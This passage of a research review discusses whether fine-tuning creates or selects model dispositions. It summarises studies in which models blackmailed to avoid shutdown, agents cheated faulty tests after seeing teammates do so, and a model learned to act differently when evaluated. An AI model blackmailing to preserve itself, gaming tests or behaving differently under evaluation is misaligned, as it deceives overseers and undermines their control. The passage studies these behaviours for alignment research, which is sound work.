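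Bhatia and colleagues found that the same pretrained model ended up with different leanings depending on its fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning had given it dispositions it lacked. It is unclear whether fine-tuning created these dispositions or made the model favor views it could already express. Any pretrained model can write for or against immigration, and the researchers didn't examine the models' internals or check whether other traits had changed as well. The leanings persisted through preference training, but the standard datasets contained little that would change them.

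### Adding characters to the training text

If a model's conduct depends on the characters in its training text, a developer can try to improve that conduct by adding better characters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying the text about AI in the training data. For two of the models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems behave well or badly when the stakes are high. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. The documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios.

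| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices in scenarios like the documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect carried over to scenarios that no document covered. It also persisted after all the models went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

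This looks more like building a disposition than choosing one the model already had, because the documents changed what the model predicts about AI systems before post-training began. But even the version that added the documents last took about half a billion tokens of them. The ordinary model also made the good choice more than half the time, so it could already model a well-behaved AI. The scenarios are a weak test of disposition, since a model can do well on them by predicting what an AI in a document would do. The good documents also didn't prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the model on a narrow fault.

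Tice and colleagues also found that, after post-training, the model that had read more about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one that had read ordinary text. This result doesn't fit the idea that models simply imitate the examples they read. The researchers suggest that seeing a fault early in training may make it easier to target in post-training.

### Training on reasons

Earlier versions of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, sometimes resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. It first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts from similar scenarios, keeping only those in which the assistant behaved well. The model's rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on new transcripts in which the assistant also discussed its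 ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of scenarios. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

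Training doesn't work by persuading a model, so the explanations probably helped in some other way. One guess is that they made it clearer which character the developer meant. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone might be honest, timid or unaware that it had the chance. If it explains that blackmail would wrong the engineer, most of those characters no longer fit.

Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned about AI behavior from science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its better conduct depended partly on the name, which one wouldn't expect of a firmly adopted value. They also reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training models on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs, although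 the stories were not about blackmail.

The result from the advice data is the hardest one here to classify. The training used little text, and it changed conduct in situations quite unlike the training conversations. We would expect both if training had selected a character the model already knew, but a new disposition made from familiar moral concepts might behave the same way. Kutasov and colleagues also report that improvements from this kind of data and from the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, so the trait is more stable in these models than malice was in GPT-4o. Searching for the trait inside the model before training might help settle the question, though it could show only that the model already represented the trait.

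### Traits that no character had

A more direct test would be to train a model to have a trait that no existing character has. The animal preferences that pass from one model to another through lists of numbers don't meet this condition, because many characters love owls. Marks and colleagues describe two better cases. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training had included no examples of this. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model called Llama Nemotron on documents claiming that it adds type hints, which label kinds of data, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated, and also when it could infer this without being told.

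Very likely no character in the pretraining text had either trait. A defender of the persona selection model can say that the language model learned a new fact about a character and played the character accordingly, as an actor can play anyone from a description. That may well be right, but it means training can create a character as well as choose one.

Both traits carried over from a description to the model's behavior, and the model also used type hints when it had to infer that it was being evaluated. But answering in German isn't much of a value, because the model doesn't have to give up anything to do it. In a harder test, researchers could train a model to favor plans that finish on a Tuesday, even when another plan suits the user slightly better. If the model still chose Tuesday plans over slightly better ones on new kinds of tasks, and after further training, it would have acquired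 a preference that hardly anyone in its training text could have had.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Dispositions can also seem to change without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, so no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the faulty test. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

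The weights were the same throughout and every agent had the rule in its instructions, so the agents could hardly have lost the ability to recognize cheating when they opened the record. They may have learned how to cheat from it, but when Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number who cheated rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60. Approval had a larger effect. Among lone agents who read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who didn't read it. But disapproval did not stop the spread. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and about a third of the agents who saw a rejected cheat still cheated.

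The effect lasted about as long as the conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. This fits the idea that models switch between characters, since an agent may infer from the record that it belongs to a team that cheats. The result also shows that good conduct alone is a poor sign that an agent has adopted a rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. The experiment can't show what made it steadier than the others.

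Training can also improve a model's conduct without first teaching it what good conduct is. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to train ten faults out of small open models. One was deception, defined as saying something the model privately knows to be false. A model with this fault already has the relevant knowledge but acts against it.

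The researchers did not let the agents train the models on a stronger model's answers, and about three quarters of the agents' methods used answers that the small model had written itself. To reduce flattery, nearly all the methods had the model produce answers that didn't give in to the user's opinion, then trained it on them. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, in nearly all of the open-ended conversations the researchers tried, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Optimizing for a single test did not generalize in this way, so variety seems to matter for teaching more than a habit.

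In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The developers of two open models used roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million human or machine comparisons for the same stage of training. However, the early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some alignment training, so its score was not due to the 2,400 examples alone.

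Training used a small amount of data and the models' own answers, which suggests that it made the models regularly do what they could already do. That still counts as a new disposition if it lasts. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the models might lose their honesty as easily as GPT-4o lost its malicious behavior.
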